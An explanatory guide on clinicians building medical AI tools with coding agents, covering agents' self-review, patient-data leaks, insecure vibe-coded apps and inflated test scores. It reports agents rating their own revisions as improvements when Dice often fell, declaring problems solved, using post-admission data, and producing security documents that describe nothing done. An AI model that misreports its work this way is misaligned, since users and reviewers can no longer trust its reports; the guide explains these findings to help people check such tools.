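On the last task, the agent's program scored far higher than nnU-Net, but neither was useful. The score on a clinician's own task is therefore a better guide than the average. Cao and colleagues also used the best of several runs for each task. The median run reached 95% of nnU-Net's score on the two-dimensional tasks, which is closer to what a clinician could expect from a single run.

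Coding agents have clearly improved, and the best evidence is the repeat of the ReX-MLE tasks, because the tasks stayed the same. The size of the improvement is harder to determine because nobody seems to have run the agents from the Cao study on the ReX-MLE tasks, and both the workflow and the amount of human help changed along with the models. None of these studies tested whether a model was safe or useful in patient care.

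### Agents misjudge their own revisions

An agent can check its work against labelled images while it is building a model, but not once the model is running on new patients. To test how agents review results without labels, Cao and colleagues froze each finished program and had the same agent review its outlines on up to 50 test cases per task. The agent could see the image with the program's outline drawn on it, but not the correct outline. It could revise each outline up to five times and had to rate the result from 0 to 100 every time.

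Reviewing raised the mean Dice score slightly, by 0.027 overall, and from 0.173 to 0.264 on the worst tenth of outlines. Most of the improvement came in the first round, when the agents removed large areas that obviously didn't belong.

The agents were very poor at judging whether a revision had worked. They revised 2,107 cases and rated the new version higher in 91% of them, but the Dice score rose in only 50%. In one case, the agent's rating rose from 45 to 65 while the Dice score fell from 0.85 to 0.46. The ratings gave a rough idea of which cases were difficult, but they didn't reliably show whether a revision had made a case better or worse.

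This wasn't because the agents were unable to draw better outlines. In a second experiment, Cao and colleagues told them the true Dice score after each revision, without showing them the correct outline. They started from the same programs and the same cases:

| | Agent reviews its own work | Agent also learns the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice (0.659 before review) | 0.689 | 0.790 |
| Failed outlines rescued | 30% | 85% |
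| Outlines still failing | 19% | 4% |

When given the true score, the agents beat nnU-Net, which averaged 0.765 on these outlines, but the comparison is unfair because nnU-Net wasn't given that score. A hospital couldn't provide the score, because calculating it requires the correct outline, and a hospital that already had the outline wouldn't need the model.

The researchers found no substitute for the true score. Making the agents complete all five rounds without a score raised the Dice score by only 0.004 after the first round, compared with 0.119 when the agents knew the true score. The researchers also let the agents train a second model to estimate the quality of an outline. This model distinguished good cases from bad ones fairly well, but it was little help in choosing between two versions of the same case, and it typically brought the results no closer to those achieved with the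 true score.

This affects clinicians who can't read code more than it affects engineers, who can examine the agent's changes. When such a clinician reports a problem, the agent usually makes a change and then describes the problem as solved. The clinician has to rely on that claim, which in this experiment was right about half the time for outlines without a reference. Asking the agent to look again is a weak check.

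A separate reviewer may help catch some kinds of error. In Liu and colleagues' system, the agents that write the code can't approve their own results. Another process takes a fixed copy of the code and checks how it split the data, how it calculated the score and whether any predictions are missing. These checks are useful and don't require the clinician to understand the code. Liu and colleagues haven't yet run the system without the reviewer, so we don't know how much the reviewer helps. It also relies on labelled data and can't check an outline for a new patient.

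Even a correct score doesn't protect a clinician whose request leaves out something important. In *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents built models to predict deaths in hospital. Both GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek Flash used information recorded after the prediction in ten out of ten runs, but in none of ten when the instructions limited them to what was known at admission. A doctor would find that limit too obvious to mention, but the request has to include it, along with any suspected shortcuts and the number of false alarms that staff can tolerate.

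Clinicians have an advantage over the agent because they can often produce the correct answer themselves. A radiologist who can't read code can still outline the strokes on 50 scans and store the scans and outlines where the agent can't access them. After every revision, the radiologist runs the old and new versions on these scans and compares the scores. If the agent never sees the results for individual scans, and the radiologist doesn't repeat the comparison too many times, the scores will show whether the revision worked. Someone who can't read the scans either, such as a manager building a tool for another department, needs a colleague to outline the strokes.

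## Applications clinicians build on language models, and the risks to patient data

A clinician can build an application around an existing language model in a day by describing it to an AI that writes the code. The application might draft discharge letters or question patients before an appointment. It will often handle the names, symptoms and treatment of current patients, which makes ordinary software mistakes much more serious.

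### The parts of an application

A tool that drafts discharge letters might have a web page as its interface, with a box for the ward notes and a button. When the doctor presses the button, the program adds the notes after instructions that the builder wrote in advance, such as "leave a gap if the notes don't give a dose". It sends this message to a language model, which may run on a company's servers or on a computer in the hospital. The program then displays the reply, and may save the notes and the letter in a database.

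Some applications also look up documents. The program divides a set of guidelines into short passages and calculates an embedding for each one, much as an image encoder does for an X-ray. When someone asks a question, the program finds the passages with the most similar embeddings and adds them to the message so that the model can base its answer on them. AmyloGPT, a chatbot about a rare heart disease, draws on guidelines and was built without code. In *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality*, blinded raters preferred its answers to those of board-certified cardiologists. That result is not evidence that the program around a model is secure.

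| Part | What vibe coding usually produces | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | A page that works when people use it as expected | Error handling, such as a warning that a letter is incomplete |
| Instructions to the model | Wording that works on the builder's own examples | Saved versions, and test cases to rerun after each change |
| Retrieved documents | A search of the uploaded files | A routine for replacing outdated guidelines |
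| Stored records | A database that saves and displays entries | Access control, backups, and a log of who opened which record |
| Call to the model | A working connection to an outside service | Limits on what the program sends, and a plan for when the service fails |

These gaps are easy to miss because they don't show up in a demonstration. A page that shows a doctor the right patient's letter looks the same whether or not a stranger could also see the letter.

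Even careful builders skip some checks. A medical physicist used AI to write software that tracks the radioactive seeds doctors implant to treat cancer. According to *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management*, no outside engineer reviewed the code and there were no automated tests. The physicist and the department's staff tested the program by hand, partly while using it in the clinic. Manual tests can show that the program works today, but after every change somebody has to repeat them or trust that nothing else broke.

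Programs become harder to maintain as they grow. *Simulator development using natural language* describes a ventilator training simulator that a clinician built with a language model in 40 hours. The model kept repeating similar code instead of reusing it, and the program grew to a single file of nearly 2,300 lines. Someone who corrects a calculation in one part of such a file may not know that it is repeated elsewhere.

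### From a description to a working program

*Vibe coding for clinicians* (Ong, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026), a guide by clinicians who build such tools themselves, describes three ways to build a program with a language model. A clinician can ask an ordinary chatbot for code, copy it into a separate editor and run it there. This takes a lot of copying back and forth, and the chatbot may not have access to the whole program. A clinician can instead use a browser platform such as Lovable or Replit, which writes the code, runs it, sets up a database and puts the result online. Ong and colleagues consider this the easiest option for beginners, although the program then depends on the vendor. The third option is a coding agent such as Claude Code, which they think suits experienced developers best.

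The guide's workflow is the same for all three. In one of its examples, an eye doctor wanted a calculator to count the weeks since a patient's last injection. Patients with certain eye diseases need regular injections, and doctors use that count to help set the date of the next one.

1. The doctor decides on the smallest version that would be useful, which here is a page that turns two dates into weeks and days.
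2. The doctor describes it in a prompt, including details such as a second date that defaults to today.
3. The doctor tests the result, with awkward cases as well as normal ones. Entering the dates in the wrong order would be a good test.
4. If something fails, the doctor pastes the error message back and asks for an explanation as well as a correction.
5. The doctor saves the prompts and a copy of the working version.
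6. The doctor adds the next feature with another small request, because a sweeping one can change parts that already worked.

The calculator took less than 15 minutes to build and saves about 30 seconds per patient. The doctor reviewed the code and checked the results by hand. The calculator stores no patient data and only its maker uses it, so it falls into the lowest of the three risk tiers that Ong and colleagues propose.

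Another example, the Cataract Calendar, prints a schedule of eyedrops for patients to follow after surgery. A team built the prototype on Lovable for a competition at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The steps were similar, but an error here could lead a patient to take the wrong drops. The team therefore plans quality checks and a hospital review of how the tool handles data before trying it in surgical care.

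### PostVisit.ai

The best-known application of this kind is PostVisit.ai, which helps patients understand what a doctor told them. It can work from a transcript of the visit, laboratory results, smartwatch data and clinical guidelines, and it passes some questions to the doctor. Michał Nedoszytko, a cardiologist in Brussels, built it in seven days in February 2026 and came third in a competition run by Anthropic.

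Nedoszytko didn't type his app's code in the traditional way, but he had programming experience. He told ReachMD that he started coding at about 15 and had since built a hospital record system and software for managing doctors' shifts. About 13,000 people applied to the competition he entered, and the organisers let 500 take part. MedBound Times' *Doctor Builds AI Medical App Without Coding* gives the mistaken impression that a novice beat 13,000 competitors.

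Nedoszytko spent two or three hours discussing the system with Claude Code and turning the discussion into a requirements document, which set out who the users were, what the program should produce and how to check that it worked. Claude Code then built a first version in 40 minutes, and he spent several days correcting it. A beginner could copy this method but, without his experience, would find it harder to know what belongs in the document. Nedoszytko's list includes the database, servers and security, which users don't see.

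In ICT&Health's *Doctors can now turn ideas into working AI tools in days* (2026), Nedoszytko called the demonstration a hackathon prototype that was not ready for clinical use, and said that professional engineers still need to review such software for security, code quality and regulatory compliance. He told ReachMD that the demonstration included steps towards compliance with US privacy law, but that these did not make it ready for production. According to Loading Dose AI's *The demo works. That's the easy part* (2026), he has also written in the journal NEJM AI about what the demonstration left out. NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Abridge’s Dr. Michal Nedoszytko on Physicians Who Build Software* reports that Nedoszytko, who now works at the medical AI company Abridge, distinguishes firmly between making software and making it safe.

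### Sokrates AI

*Physician-Led AI Development in Primary Care* (Nassehi, 2026) describes Sokrates AI, a chatbot that asked patients about their problem before they saw the doctor. Damoun Nassehi, a Norwegian physician without formal software training, built almost all of it by describing it to AI coding tools. Nassehi put it on a server that complied with European data protection law and used it informally with about 20 patients over one month in autumn 2025.

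The chatbot seemed most useful for consultations by written message and for patients who wanted to talk about psychological or social problems. Nassehi, a doctor, got it to real patients without an engineer, but stopped using it because putting it into practice took too much work and simpler alternatives were available for routine use. The project had too few patients and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot improved care.

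Nedoszytko had a similar problem with PreVisit.ai, an earlier tool that also questions patients before a visit. He told ReachMD that doctors wouldn't adopt it as a separate program, so his team had to build it into the electronic records system they already used. By his count, it has now handled 100,000 visits. Connecting a program to hospital records usually requires the hospital's permission and the record vendor's cooperation, which a coding agent can't supply.

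### Nanfang Hospital's shared platform

In April 2026, Nanfang Hospital in China signed an agreement with the technology company Huawei for HAIP, a shared platform where the hospital's doctors describe what they want in ordinary language and a no-code tool generates a prototype. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 interviewed several of the doctors for *在南方医院，临床医生开始「造」AI工具*.

Xie Di, a kidney specialist with no programming experience, wanted help with atypical haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a rare disease in which tiny clots block small blood vessels. About a quarter of patients die in the acute phase. Treatment works best within a day or two of the first symptoms, but the evidence is often scattered across several departments. Xie's team built a tool that works through the possible diagnoses in order and simulates the opinions of eight specialists. If the opinions conflict, it looks for missing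 data, compares the evidence for each view and leaves the decision to a doctor. The team built the prototype in ten days.

Huo Zhifeng, an obstetrician who also couldn't code, built a simulator for training junior doctors to treat severe bleeding after birth. The language model drafts a case from anonymised records, and a teacher approves the case. Fixed rules written by doctors decide how the simulated patient responds to treatment. This division of labour is sensible because a language model might let the same patient recover in one session and die in the next after identical treatment. Drafting a report on the trainee's performance takes about four seconds, compared with the 15 to 20 minutes a teacher needed.

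The article reads partly like an advertisement for the platform, and it gives no figures on how often Xie's tool is right. The team has not yet connected the tool to the hospital's record system. Still, a shared platform could solve the technical and financial problems of keeping a system running, which individual builders often can't. A liver team at the same hospital had tried one system for coordinating specialists, found it too technical and too expensive to keep running, and set the idea aside for ten years.

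### Pasting records into a chatbot

Patient data can leak even when no one has built an application. Tahoe Forest Health System in California learned on 18 September 2026 that an employee had entered emergency department records into ChatGPT to analyse them. The records included surnames, first initials, record numbers, diagnoses, and arrival and discharge times, according to Loading Dose AI. The health system has not said how many patients were affected. It has since restricted access to AI tools on its network and retrained its staff.

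Several other US hospitals reported similar incidents that year. An employee of Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center uploaded a spreadsheet with patients' names, record numbers and medicines to an AI tool that the hospital hadn't approved (*Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients*, 2026). Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients (Diaz, 2026). At Loma Linda University Health (2026), someone uploaded a file with record numbers and dates of birth during a study that an ethics board had approved.

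Removing patients' names is not enough to protect their privacy. The data that staff at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered into AI tools contained no names but included record numbers, examination dates and clinical details. Weill Cornell paused the research involved and asked for the data to be deleted, according to *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026). The same article cites a survey by the trade publication HIPAA Journal, in which 40% of hospital staff said they had come across colleagues using unauthorised AI tools and 20% admitted using one themselves.

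HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally requires a hospital to have a signed agreement with any company that handles patient data for it. *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Liability* (2026) examines the case of an emergency physician who accidentally violates HIPAA by using a public chatbot. A company may sign such an agreement for one version of its product but not another, so a familiar brand name offers no protection. Holland & Hart's *AI Chatbots and HIPAA* (2026) therefore advises providers to confirm that an agreement covers the exact product tier they use.

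### Leaks from the finished program

A finished application can send out patient data every time someone uses it. The discharge letter tool sends the ward notes to whichever company runs its model, though the doctor sees only a button on a hospital computer. The program may also copy the notes into an error log that another company stores.

An application built with a language model can leave its database open. *An AI Vibe Coding Horror Story* (Brunner, 2026) describes a medical appointment at which someone at the practice mentioned building a patient management system with AI after watching a video. Brunner, a Swiss software developer, examined the system. Within thirty minutes he could read and change every patient's record, according to widal in *Vibe Coding doesn't democratize software engineering*. The application also sent recordings of appointments to AI services in the United States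 for automatic summaries.

The application was a single web page, and all its security checks ran in the visitor's browser. The database behind it had no access control, so anyone could bypass the page and request the records directly with one typed command. The page might have looked secure to its builder because the checks worked for people who used it normally. To protect the records, the database itself has to check each user's identity and return only the records that user is allowed to see.

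Other builders have unknowingly made the same mistake. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) cites a 2025 record of a vulnerability in websites generated by Lovable that could let people get data from the sites' databases without logging in. The researchers also found a vibe-coded platform for healthcare providers that exposed a large amount of customer information. A separate flaw would have let an attacker take full control of its server.

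Some applications are public. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that the security company Red Access found 380,000 public items made with four popular tools, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive corporate data. One was a hospital application containing summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. Some of the tools made new applications public unless the user changed a setting. Red Access has a commercial interest in such findings, and two of the platforms complained that it hadn't given them the addresses they needed to check its claims. Axios verified several exposed applications itself, including one that listed a health company's clinical trials, but it didn't name the hospital application among them.

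### How common security flaws are

Deng and colleagues provide the best current estimate. They collected 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable had written at least 90% of the code, and randomly selected 200 of the web applications that were already online. They examined each one with four combinations of AI tools and security instructions, then used software to remove duplicate reports and test whether an attacker could exploit each flaw. Two of the researchers reviewed the remaining flaws.

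They found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about six per application, and 91% of the applications had at least one. They rated about two-thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical. Broken access control, the fault in Brunner's case, was among the most common kinds.

The study covered many kinds of web applications, so the rate for medical ones could be higher or lower. A private hospital tool is also harder for an outsider to reach than a public website. Every application in the sample was vibe-coded, so the 91% rate doesn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do. But that comparison matters less than the absolute rate to a clinician about to put patient records online.

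Deng and colleagues tried different ways of reducing the flaws. Asking for software that was ready for real use and adding security rules to the agent worked best, but neither eliminated them.

### Matching the safeguard to the route

| Route | Where patient data is most at risk | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The clinician pastes in real records to explain the task | Use invented patients; keep real records to a tool the hospital has approved |
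| Browser platform | The vendor stores the data and may publish the application | Set the application to private, then try to open records while logged out and from a second account |
| Coding agent | The agent can read files, install software and put the program online | Work in an isolated folder without patient files; have an engineer review the code before anyone else uses it |

Synthetic data (records of invented patients) takes the least effort of these safeguards and works however the application is built. A clinician can write twenty fictional discharge summaries in an afternoon, covering cases such as a patient with two surnames, one with no recorded allergies and one whose notes contradict each other. No patient is harmed if the program leaks them, and the clinician can reuse them to test the program after each change.

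A useful tool eventually needs real patient records. An on-site model keeps the text inside the hospital, and an approved outside service at least operates under a contract. Neither protects a database that accepts requests from unauthorized users, so choosing either one doesn't remove the need to check the rest of the program.

For a program that stores patient records, that check should involve a software engineer. An AI reviewer can help, but a clinician can't rely on one alone. In the Deng study, AI auditors reported 2,125 possible flaws after duplicates were removed, and further checking eliminated 44% of them. A clinician who can't read code has no good way to tell which warnings to act on.

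Medical physicists disagree about how much extra checking AI-written code needs. In *AI‐coded radiation therapy software requires unique quality assurance* (Witztum and Wang), Wang argues that existing rules already require software to be safe and that clinical staff have neither the access nor the expertise to check how a vendor wrote it. Witztum replies that this applies to commercial products, while software that clinics write for themselves is growing fastest. He also points to errors that human programmers rarely make. In a 2025 analysis of more than half a million code samples, about one in five of the software packages that language models recommended did not exist. Newer models may do this less often, but in *When the Vibes Are Off*, Kemper (2025) explains that an attacker can publish harmful software under a name that models tend to invent, and a coding agent may then install it.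 For clinician-built tools, Witztum has the better case, because there is no vendor to check them.

A reviewer should therefore get a list of every outside package in the program and confirm that each is genuine. The coding agent can produce the list, but its approval alone isn't enough. Kemper warns that agents can also generate security documents that look convincing but don't describe anything the builder did.

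Finally, the tool needs a named maintainer. Ong and colleagues recommend one for any tool that a team shares, and they also recommend having a second person review its logic and telling the IT department about it. Otherwise the tool becomes "shadow IT", software that staff depend on but the hospital doesn't know about. The maintainer installs security updates, removes the accounts of people who leave, and reruns the test cases when the company behind the language model changes it. The maintainer also needs the authority to switch the tool off, and staff need to know how to work without it.

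## Why a high test score can mislead

A model's test score is an estimate of how well it will do on new patients. Mistakes in preparing the data can make that estimate far too high, and the software usually gives no warning, because its arithmetic is correct. Some of these mistakes are forms of data leakage, a term that has nothing to do with exposing patient records. Others include giving the model a misleading clue or testing it on the wrong patients. A clinician can check for most of these mistakes without reading code.

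### The same patient in both sets

A brain MRI scan consists of many slices. A tool that treats each slice as a separate image may put some of a patient's slices in the training set and others in the test set. Suppose each patient has ten slices, and the tool holds out a random 20% of all slices for testing. A patient stays out of the training set only if all ten slices land in the test set, which has a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Practically every patient in the test set is therefore also in the training set. One person's slices look alike, so the model can recognise the person and repeat the label it learned, without learning anything about the disease.

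In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters by training three networks to tell patients from healthy people, splitting the data once by patient and once by slice. The ranges cover the three networks.

| Data | Test accuracy, split by patient | Test accuracy, split by slice |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, 200 people | 66–69% | 94–99% |
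| Alzheimer's disease, 34 people | 54–57% | 99% |
| Parkinson's disease, 200 people | 47–48% | 94–96% |
| Random labels, 200 people | 49–53% | 94–96% |

In the last row, the researchers gave each person a made-up diagnosis. No model can predict a made-up diagnosis for a new person, so the correct accuracy is about 50%, but splitting by slice gave about 95%. The leak also hid the usual drop in accuracy from having little data. With 34 people instead of 200, accuracy fell when the team split by patient but stayed just as high when it split by slice. The networks fitted their training data too closely, and better ones might have narrowed the gap.

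This mistake may explain some published results that others can't reproduce. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes an attempt to repeat work by Odusami and colleagues, who had reported accuracies of up to 99.99%. The second team came much closer to those accuracies when it split the data by slice rather than by patient, although its best accuracy was only about 90%.

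Duplicate images cause the same problem. A popular Kaggle collection of 7,200 brain MRI images comes with its own test set. In February 2026, its curator released a new version and stated that it had no duplicates and no overlap between the training and test sets. In *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026) found that 79% of the test images had a copy in the training set, often mirrored or rotated. They then traced the tumour images to the original collections to find out which patients they came from. Only 87 of the 1,600 test images had no detectable link to the training set.

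To check for this kind of leakage, the clinician needs a spreadsheet with one row per image, giving the patient's number and the set the image is in. Sorting it by patient number shows whether any patient is in more than one set. If the dataset has no patient numbers, looking for copied images helps but can't rule out leakage, because two different slices from one patient aren't copies. In that case, the safest solution is to test the model on images from a different source.

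### Information from after the diagnosis

A model meant to predict a disease should use only what staff know when it makes the prediction. Hospital tables often contain later information too, such as the antibiotic a doctor prescribed after diagnosing sepsis. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. Such a model would score well on old records, but it can't help with new patients who haven't been diagnosed, because they wouldn't yet be taking those drugs.

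Sometimes one of a model's input variables is part of the definition of the disease. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. According to *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, 122 of 169 AI studies tried to recognise disease that was already present, and many of them used the laboratory values that define it. Such a model can be useful for sorting records automatically, but an AUROC close to 1 shows only that it has learned the definition, and doesn't show that it could predict the disease early.

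Splitting the data by patient doesn't help here, because the test set contains the same giveaway. The clinician should list every variable, note when staff would learn its value, and remove any they would learn only after the prediction. Retraining the model on only the variable it relies on most also helps. If the score barely changes, that variable may be the diagnosis in another form. A clinician may do this better than an engineer, since it takes medical knowledge to see that a particular drug or blood test reveals the diagnosis.

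### Processing the data before splitting them

When few patients in a dataset have the disease, a builder may use synthetic oversampling to even out the numbers. The best-known method, SMOTE, picks a patient with the disease, finds another with similar values, and creates a synthetic patient somewhere between the two. This is legitimate if the builder first splits the data into training and test sets, then oversamples only the training set. If the builder oversamples before splitting, the training set will contain synthetic patients blended from real patients in the test set. The model is then trained on data that closely resembles the test cases, which can inflate its test score.

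Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, compared oversampling before cross-validation with the correct order on 15 datasets. Radiomics turns a scan into hundreds or thousands of measurements of shape and texture. Oversampling too early raised the AUROC by up to 0.34, with larger increases when the disease was rarer in the data. On purely random data, where the AUROC should be 0.5, it produced values of up to 0.90. Removing surplus healthy patients instead of adding artificial sick ones caused a much smaller error, at most about 0.04.

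Demircioğlu also applied this finding to a study by Hinzpeter and colleagues, which reported that radiomics could detect bone metastases invisible to radiologists on CT, with an AUROC of 0.85. The study's methods section describes oversampling before the split. Based on how unbalanced the data were, Demircioğlu roughly estimates that the true AUROC could be between 0.65 and 0.70, which would make the claim much weaker. Nobody has rerun the analysis to confirm this.

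Choosing variables before setting aside the test patients is a similar mistake. With 1,000 measurements per scan and 100 patients, some measurements will correlate with the diagnosis by chance. If the builder uses all the patients to pick the best measurements, the ones picked will also correlate by chance in the test set. In *Measuring the bias of incorrect application of feature selection when using cross-validation* (Demircioğlu, 2021), this mistake raised the AUROC by up to 0.15.

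Counting the test patients can reveal oversampling done before the data was split. Suppose 100 of a dataset's 1,000 patients have the disease. A 20% test set should contain about 200 patients, 20 of them with the disease. If the report instead shows 180 with the disease and 180 without, the software created 800 artificial patients before the split. Training on meaningless labels can reveal that someone chose the variables too early, which counting can't detect.

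### Training on meaningless labels

In *Code-free machine learning for classification of central nervous system histopathology images*, Jungo and Hewer trained two no-code platforms to sort microscope images of a single type of brain tumour by whether the case's accession number, the serial number a laboratory gives each specimen, was even or odd. The dataset had 251 images from 26 even-numbered cases and 249 from 25 odd-numbered ones. The number is unrelated to the tissue, so accuracy should have been about 50%. Google's AutoML reported 80.8% and Microsoft's Custom Vision 78%.

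The models failed when Jungo and Hewer tried them on new cases. Google's model correctly labelled 82% of the odd-numbered images but 34% of the even-numbered ones, and Microsoft's got 88% and 6%. A model that called every image odd would get 100% and 0%, so these results are close to guessing.

A second experiment helps explain the high scores. The researchers put half of each tumour's images in one group and half in the other, so recognising the tumour in an image no longer revealed the image's group. The reported accuracy fell to about 45%. In the first experiment, the platforms had probably learned to recognise individual cases, because each platform drew its test images from the same cases as its training images.

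A clinician can repeat the test on any no-code platform:

1. Choose about 50 patients with the same diagnosis and several images each.
2. Toss a coin for each patient and put all of that patient's images in folder A or folder B. A coin is safer than a record number, which may depend on the clinic or the year.
3. Train a model to tell A from B, with the same settings as the real model.
4. Compare the reported accuracy with 50%. With 50 test images, luck alone can easily produce anything from 36% to 64%, and the range is wider if many images come from the same patient. It is therefore worth repeating the test with new coin tosses.

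All of a patient's images should get the same random label. If each image gets its own, recognising the patient doesn't help the model, and the test won't detect the leak. Someone using a coding agent can ask it to shuffle the diagnoses between patients and rerun everything from the start, including any oversampling or choice of variables.

A bad result means the reported score is unreliable, but the real model may still be good. The same two platforms reported accuracies of 98.4% and 96.9% for distinguishing two kinds of brain tumour, and on new cases they correctly identified between 95% and 98% of each kind. A good result doesn't rule out every problem. Random labels have no connection with the treatment or the scanner, so the test can't detect whether a model relies on either one.

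### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning happens when a model learns an irrelevant feature because it is easier to learn than the disease, as with the pneumothorax model that reacted to chest drains. The model's score then stays high on test data with the same shortcut but falls at a hospital without it.

Combining data from different sources often creates shortcuts. In the Kaggle brain collection, the images without tumours came from different sources than most of the images with them. Duong and colleagues trained a simple program using only each image's dimensions and whether it was stored in colour. It classified images as tumour or no tumour with 91.8% accuracy, compared with 75% for a program that labels every image "tumour". Keeping each patient's images together did not lower the program's accuracy, which was then 93.0%.

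Shortcuts can also be hard to see. Kapoor and Narayanan describe pneumonia models that learned from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on another's because the hospitals produce images in subtly different ways. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites work by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, who found that COVID-19 models relied on features other than the disease and failed at new hospitals.

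Clinicians can discover a shortcut by testing a model on unusual images. Jungo and Hewer trained a model to distinguish lung from liver tissue, and it seemed accurate until they tested it on a small piece of liver on an empty background, which it classified as lung. Lung tissue is full of air spaces, so the model may have measured how much of the picture was empty. Adding a few similar liver images to the training set solved the problem.

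A more systematic check starts with a spreadsheet of each image's hospital, scanner, date, dimensions and file type. If the diseased and healthy images differ on any of these, the model could be using that difference. The clinician can also shrink every image to a tiny thumbnail with ordinary photo software and retrain the model. When Duong and colleagues shrank the brain images to 8 by 8 pixels, a program still sorted them into four categories with 78.9% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A large tumour might show up even at that size, so a high score suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one. For a condition visible only in fine detail, such as a hairline fracture, a high score would be strong evidence of a shortcut.

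### Picking the best of 30 versions

When a coding agent keeps the highest-scoring of 30 model versions, it favours versions that scored well by luck, because each score depends partly on which patients happen to be in the validation set. This makes the winner look better than it is, an effect called selection optimism.

Suppose all 30 versions have a true AUROC of 0.85, and their scores have independent random errors with a standard error of 0.02. The largest of 30 such errors averages about two standard errors, or 0.04, so the top-scoring version will score about 0.89 even though it is no better than the others.

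In practice the effect is smaller, because the agent scores every version on the same patients. If those patients are easy, all 30 scores rise together, which doesn't help one version beat another. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, selection optimism is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 would halve it to 0.02.

The effect can still be large when there are few patients and many measurements. Demircioğlu (2026), in *Measuring the optimistic bias of cross-validation in radiomics*, tested this on 32 radiomics datasets using cross-validation, which divides the patients into groups and scores each group in turn with a model trained on the others. When the same scores were used both to choose a model and to report its performance, they were too high by an average of 0.06 to 0.13, depending on the method. In one typical set-up, the average AUROC was 0.75 in cross-validation and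 0.66 on patients kept aside. Reserving some patients for a separate score removed nearly all of the excess. On 110 simpler datasets, with more patients than measurements, the excess was only about 0.01.

A clinician should ask which dataset a reported score comes from and how many versions of the model the builder tried. The test score is a reliable estimate of performance on new patients only while nobody uses it to make choices about the model. If someone dislikes a no-code tool's test result, retrains the model five times and keeps the version with the best test score, they have used the test set as a second validation set. A log of every time someone looked at the test score lets a reviewer check for this. If there were many looks, data from the next few months' patients can serve as a new test set.

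### Test patients who are too easy

A test can be free of leaks and shortcuts and still mislead if its patients differ from those the model will be used on. Suppose a model finds 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If 80% of the diseased patients in the test set have severe cases, the model's sensitivity is 88%. On a ward where only 40% of diseased patients have severe cases, its sensitivity is 74%.

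A model's test score also depends on which patients without the disease are in the test set. Pneumonia is easier to tell apart from healthy lungs than from heart failure, which can cause similar breathlessness and also an abnormal X-ray. A model whose specificity was measured only on healthy volunteers will therefore raise false alarms more often in an emergency department than it did in testing.

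Researchers sometimes remove difficult cases to get clean labels. Kapoor and Narayanan mention an autism study that left out borderline cases. Excluding them is understandable if experts can't agree on the label, but the score then applies only to people whose diagnosis was already fairly clear.

To check whether the test set resembles the patients the model is meant for, the clinician finds out how patients were selected and who was left out, then compares the test patients with, say, the last 100 consecutive patients for whom staff would have used the model. The comparison can start with age, severity and the final diagnosis of those without the disease. If the groups differ, the clinician can calculate sensitivity separately for mild and severe cases. These figures are more useful than the overall one if there are enough patients of each kind.

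### Flawed scores in published research

By 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan had found 22 papers that identified leakage in earlier research, affecting 294 studies across 17 fields. They define leakage more broadly than most, and include unrepresentative test patients. Their running list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 studies in 30 fields by May 2024.

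These totals aren't error rates, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for papers that reported problems. They think the true number is much higher. Most of the fields are medical, but in *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* they suggest that this is because medical researchers put more effort into checking their field's work.

Researchers built many flawed COVID-19 models very quickly. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) looked for models that diagnosed the disease or predicted its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. They found 2,212 studies, of which 415 passed the first screening. Only 61 were documented well enough to review in detail, and none of their models was of potential clinical use. The version published in 2021 covers 62 studies and is the review that found children's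 lungs among the healthy scans.

The reviewers judged 54 of the 61 studies to be at high risk of bias. Only 13 reported an external test, and in one of those the "external" dataset included both datasets the model had been trained on. Among the deep-learning papers that failed the quality screening, 61% didn't properly explain how the researchers chose the final model, so readers can't judge how much picking the best-scoring model inflated the reported score.

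The rush of the pandemic could explain some of this, but research on kidney disease has similar problems without such an emergency. The kidney review, published in October 2026, covers 169 studies from 2021 to 2026. It rated 164 of the 169 at high risk of bias in how they evaluated their models, and none at low risk. In 136 of them, the reviewers couldn't identify a clearly independent test. Only 21 studies, or 12%, tested a model on patients from elsewhere, compared with 21% of the COVID-19 studies. These figures don't show that practice has got worse, because the two reviews used different rules and the COVID-19 team had already discarded the poorly documented papers. The kidney review also combines six years of work, which could hide a recent improvement, though it offers no evidence of one.

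When the kidney researchers did test their models elsewhere, scores usually fell. One model's AUROC dropped from 0.93 to 0.85, which may still be useful. A moderate fall like this is normal, and a clinician should be more suspicious of a paper that reports a 99% score and no outside test.

### Do experts make fewer of these mistakes?

No study seems to have compared how often clinicians and machine-learning experts make these mistakes on similar projects, but specialists certainly make them. Demircioğlu looked at 34 radiomics papers from 2023 that dealt with unbalanced data. Five appeared to have oversampled too early, so most probably did it correctly. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, says he has had several failures of this kind in his own work and expects to have more.

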